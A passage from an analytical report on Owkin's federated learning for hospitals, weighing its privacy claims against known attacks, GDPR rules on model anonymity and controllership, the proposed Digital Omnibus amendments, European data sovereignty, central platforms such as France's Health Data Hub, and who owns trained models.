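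Cremonesi, Vesin and colleagues, who were developing a rival system called Fed-BioMed, reviewed Substra's federated learning library in *Open, Transparent and Trusted Federated Learning for Real-world Healthcare Applications* (2023) and found neither defence built in. They reviewed the open-source library, so Owkin's commercial version may have had both. Owkin certainly had secure aggregation for MELLODDY's drug companies.

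FedECA, the survival analysis that linked three cancer centres, provides the clearest evidence about a hospital project. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues describe secure aggregation as a layer that "could be added", which implies that they ran the analysis without it. They tried differential privacy only on the first step, which models each patient's chance of receiving a treatment, and found that even this harmed the statistics.

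They also acknowledge that an attacker could in theory exploit the sums the centres send. Some of these sums cover the patients still under observation at a given date. Late in a study, a centre may have only one such patient left, so its sum describes that person alone. Secure aggregation would hide that sum among the other centres' figures. Without it, the team recorded every quantity the centres exchange, so that experts could audit the software, and relied on a trusted third party as the aggregator.

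Owkin states on its undated page about federated learning that only "encrypted" models travel between partners. Encryption in transit protects an update from eavesdroppers on the network, but not from the aggregator, which decrypts it.

### "Complete privacy" or less risk

This evidence, some of it from Owkin's own staff, contradicts Clozel's 2020 promise of "complete privacy". Differential privacy could support a more limited promise, with a stated ε, but FedECA's final analysis didn't use it, and the public accounts don't show that any other Owkin hospital project did.

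The claim that federated learning is less risky than pooling is much stronger, at least for the risk from the central party. A host with pooled records can read them, while an aggregator receives only numbers computed from them, so it can't learn more about the records than the host could. In the realistic tests on medical images, it learned very little. It is less clear that it would learn so little from clinical notes or small tables of patient data.

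Federated learning can reveal more to the other hospitals in a project than pooling the data would. A partner in pooled training may see only the finished model, but in federated learning it usually receives a new averaged model every round, and SRATTA shows that a curious partner could use that series to recover records. A hospital that trusts the host but not its fellow participants might therefore be safer pooling its data, unless the federated project adds defences like those Marchand and colleagues tested.

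## GDPR, hospital control and European data sovereignty

In its February 2021 article, Owkin wrote that with federated learning, hospitals and research centres "keep control over data governance and GDPR compliance". A search found no statement about GDPR by Clozel himself, so this is the company's argument rather than his.

The claim is accurate about who is responsible, because the hospital decides which projects may use its records and answers to the regulator if its own processing breaks the law. But a hospital could wrongly take the claim to mean that federated learning ensures compliance.

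### Training on site is still processing

GDPR covers almost anything a computer does with personal data, so training a model on the hospital's own server isn't exempt just because the records stay there. *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) makes this point, which is uncontroversial. Staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote the briefing with Spain's data protection agency, but it isn't an EDPS policy position.

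Suppose four hospitals want to train a tumour model on pseudonymised slides, with Owkin as the aggregator. Under GDPR, each hospital needs a legal basis for the training. Each also needs a specific exception to GDPR's ban on processing health data, such as the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits scientific research.

The hospitals must also state a specific purpose. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, tells them to expect details such as the type of model, what it should do, and whether anyone intends to sell it. "Cancer research" is therefore probably too vague if Owkin plans to license the model to drug companies.

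Patients have a right to know about the training, in language they can understand. The European Union briefing adds that they should also be told that someone might reconstruct data from the updates or the models. Few patient leaflets are likely to explain this risk well.

The partners have to settle which of them are data controllers, meaning parties that decide why and how to process personal data. Each hospital normally will be one. If Owkin only supplies software and follows the hospitals' instructions, it is a processor, with fewer duties. If it helps choose the research question, the records and the uses of the model, it is probably a joint controller, even if it never sees a record. In a 2018 case about Facebook fan pages, the EU Court of Justice held that joint controllers don't all need access to the data. The EDPB wants the parties to work out these roles before processing starts.

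### What the method makes easier

Federated learning does help with some of GDPR's requirements, including data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose needs. Hospitals disclose much less data than they would by copying whole datasets to a host. They don't necessarily use less, because the method has no effect on how much data each site trains on, according to a footnote in the briefing.

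A hospital that keeps its records can also refuse later projects. Once a host has a copy, the hospital can rely only on a contract to prevent uses it never agreed to. According to the briefing, keeping the records therefore improves accountability, and the lower risk to patients should help when the hospital writes its data protection impact assessment, which GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

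Federated learning also makes it simpler to send data abroad. GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside Europe, which would have seriously hindered pooling French and Spanish patients' records in the United States for a study like FedECA. In a federated study, only updates or sums cross the Atlantic, and the restrictions apply to them only if they are personal data.

In pooled training, the controller must assess whether someone could identify patients from the final model. Federated training adds work, because the controller must also assess this for every kind of update that leaves a hospital. The briefing advises against assuming that either the model or the updates are anonymous.

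### When a model counts as personal data

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB in 2024 whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data, and the board said it does not. Patient information can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and it still counts if someone could extract it, even though nobody can read it directly from the parameters.

For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

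- someone extracts that person's data from the model itself;
- someone obtains that person's data, deliberately or by accident, by putting queries to the model.

The board permits only an "insignificant" likelihood. Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and any other information an attacker might have. A model that only a few employees can access may therefore pass more easily than the same model if anyone can download it online.

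The phrase "for every person" makes this test hard for medical models to pass. An attack that fails on 99% of records may still work on the one patient with an unusual tumour, and this would be easy to miss in an average success rate. The board also lists membership inference among the attacks that controllers should test against. If an attacker could tell from an update whether a hospital had trained on a given patient's data, as the MELLODDY team could tell with molecules, the hospital would struggle to argue that the update was anonymous.

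Controllers have to prove their case by documenting the privacy techniques they used, the attacks they tried and the results. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. An unconvinced regulator can find that the controller has failed in its duty of accountability. Differential privacy would help, since the board singles it out as an example of an effective technique. FedECA's record of every quantity the centres exchanged is also useful, although it doesn't prove that the exchanges were harmless.

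If the finished model is personal data, a drug company that licenses it becomes responsible for personal data about the hospitals' patients. The company needs its own legal basis and should check that the model was trained lawfully. If the model is anonymous, GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the EDPB says that even unlawful training should not affect its later use. Owkin and its customers therefore have a good commercial reason to want models to be anonymous, which is why regulators have good reason to examine claims that they are.

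### Codes without the key

Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in September 2025 in a case between the EDPS and the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the agency asked former shareholders and creditors for comments and sent some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the accountancy firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

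According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify the writers. But the agency still had a duty to inform people, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it could identify the writers. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as GDPR does.

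The second part of the ruling matters more to hospitals. A hospital can identify its patients, so it must tell them where their data are going even if the recipient can't identify anyone. The first part may help Owkin, because an aggregator with no key, no matching records and no practical means of attack could argue that the updates it receives aren't personal data for it.

But a company that pools records could make the same argument if the hospitals keep the keys, so the ruling may narrow the legal gap between the two methods. How much it narrows the gap depends on the records. Clozel's warning about genomes gives good reason to doubt that a pooled genomic dataset would stop being personal just because the host has no key.

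### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The EDPB and EDPS objected, and IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

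National governments sided with the regulators. They announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the present definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

Other parts of the position could matter more to hospitals. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes a new definition of scientific research, with exemptions from some duties, and an exception allowing the use of sensitive data to develop and run AI systems. The governments say they have added safeguards to that exception, but the campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the governments have created "massive loopholes for AI".

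None of this is law yet, so hospitals must still comply with GDPR as it stands. The European Parliament has to agree its own position before negotiations can begin. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article from Sweden's main business lobby, reports that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split in the largest party group. If the AI exception passes, it would probably make pooled training easier to justify too, weakening one reason for choosing federated learning.

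### Whose sovereignty?

Clozel's recent public statements are about sovereignty rather than compliance. People use "sovereignty" to mean three things, and a project can achieve one without the others: a hospital's power to decide who uses its data, a country's power to decide where data is stored and which laws apply to it, and Europe's ability to build AI that competes with America's.

Federated learning mainly helps hospitals, because a hospital with its own node can turn down a project. The method does little to guarantee national control, since a hospital can run its node on servers rented from an American company. It may indirectly make Europe more competitive by letting European companies learn from more patients, but American companies can use it too.

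Clozel spoke about competitiveness at the Franco-German Summit on Digital Sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025. "Europe can be number one in biological AI," he said in the announcement by Owkin, Gustave Roussy and the Charité hospital in Berlin. He argued that American companies had largely won the race for general language models, while AI for biology was still open and suited Europe's hospitals, universities and medical data. The partners planned to put biomedical data from across Europe into a common structure and build a reasoning model for biology, but they were still working out the legal framework.

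The announcement doesn't mention federated learning, and a common structure for the data would be useful whether or not anyone pooled them. Clozel's kind of sovereignty also doesn't rule out American partners. In January 2026 Owkin announced that one of its agents, Pathology Explorer, would be part of the launch of a healthcare version of Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic.

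The Estonian agreement of September 2026 is closer to national control. Owkin and Metrosert, a research organisation owned by the Estonian state, will evaluate whether K Pro can help approved researchers work with Estonian health data "inside secure national infrastructure". The data would stay under Estonian control, although the software would come from a French company. Clozel spoke of "using sovereign AI to turn national biomedical data into scientific discovery".

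This announcement doesn't mention federated learning either. It keeps part of Clozel's old argument, because the software goes to the data. But it describes approved researchers working inside a secure state system, which looks more like a central platform than a model travelling between hospitals.

### The case for central platforms

Supporters of central platforms can accept most of Clozel's criticism of companies that buy and copy patient data. They propose that a public body hold the records or arrange access to them. Researchers log in to a secure workspace, analyse the data there and take out only their results, so no drug company gets a copy of the data.

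France created its Health Data Hub in 2019 to provide this kind of access. Researchers can apply through it to use hospital data together with national health insurance records, which cover almost the whole population. Linking the two can show what happened to patients after they left hospital. A central platform also saves small hospitals the work of running a node.

The European Health Data Space extends the idea across the EU. The regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029. Public bodies will then issue permits for research, innovation and certain other uses, including training medical AI. Hospitals will have to supply the data a permit covers. Users will work in secure environments, from which they can download only non-personal data. Patients will be able to opt out.

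This would take away much of the control that Owkin promises hospitals. Hospitals can now decline a project, but they will have far less room to refuse one with a permit. In return, patients get a public body that weighs requests under published rules, and researchers don't have to persuade every hospital separately. The download rule also raises again the question of whether a model is anonymous, because a company could train a model in the secure environment but couldn't take it away if it still counted as personal data.

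The two approaches can be combined, with a central platform inside each country and federated learning between countries. Jacquemin (2025) describes STRONG-AYA, a European project on young people with cancer, in which researchers send queries to local databases and receive only aggregated results. National platforms could exchange model updates in much the same way, so that each country kept its own records.

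### The NHS "data grab"

In 2021, NHS Digital planned to gather the family doctors' records of everyone in England. Meriem Sefta and Talia Lliteras of Owkin argued against central collection in *Patient data is full of potential* (2021). They accepted that the aim was "truly laudable" but repeated the press's phrase "data grab". They argued that medical researchers, clinicians and their institutions are "the right gatekeepers" for patient data, because they work close to patients and have patients' interests at heart. Sefta and Lliteras also thought that centralising data cuts researchers off from the experts who understand it.

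The point about experts is good, and Clozel has made it too. The trust in hospitals is less convincing, because hospitals need money and want publications, and Clozel himself complained in 2020 that American hospitals sell patient data. Owkin also had a commercial interest in the answer.

In July 2021 the government responded to the protest against the English plan by dropping its start date and promising that researchers would get access only through a secure environment. The plan was still for a central platform, with better protection, rather than the federated approach that Sefta and Lliteras recommended.

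### Microsoft and the French platform

The Health Data Hub's biggest problem has been France's decision to host it on Microsoft's cloud. Critics objected that American law can compel an American company to hand over data even when the servers are in Europe. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that this risk existed but declined to suspend the platform. A month later the health minister promised to move it within two years, but the government missed that deadline.

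Because of the dispute, the platform withdrew its request to host a full copy of the national health insurance records, the dataset meant to make it so useful. In December 2023 the French data protection regulator allowed it to keep a new research database with Microsoft for three years, but regretted that no European provider could yet meet the need. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. The following month the government began looking for a host to replace Microsoft. The host may have changed since then, so a hospital asked to send data to the platform has reason to check.

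This supports the case for leaving records where they are, because a central platform makes one hosting decision for everyone and a bad choice is hard to reverse. But it is also a warning to Owkin's partners that keeping data in Europe isn't enough for national sovereignty, which also depends on which country's courts can give orders to the company that runs the servers. Owkin tells patients that it stores European centres' data on servers in Europe, and the Health Data Hub could say the same. Hospitals should ask whose courts have this power over the operators of the aggregator and the database behind Substra's log, as well as of their own nodes.

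### Who owns the model, and who profits?

A hospital can keep every record and still have no rights over the model it helped to train. GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, but it doesn't cover who owns a model or how to divide the income from it. The partners have to settle both questions by contract.

In 2020, free use of Owkin's platform may have been a fair return for a hospital that also gained expertise and publications. Whether the exchange is fair is harder to judge now that Owkin licenses patient data as well as software, as *Owkin to License K Pro and Multimodal Data to Servier* describes. The Estonian announcement gives no terms for payment or for ownership of anything K Pro helps discover.

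Substra's permissions give hospitals some leverage, because by default nobody can download a model unless the data's owners allow it. A hospital loses most of its bargaining power once it gives that permission, so it should first find out whether it can use the finished model free of charge, whether Owkin can license the model to others or build new ones from it, and whether the hospital gets a share of the income.

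Patients have less leverage than hospitals. If the model counts as personal data, they may be able to object to its use or ask to have information about them erased from it, although research exemptions can limit both rights. If the model is anonymous, patients have no GDPR rights over it, and any benefit to them depends on what their hospital negotiated.
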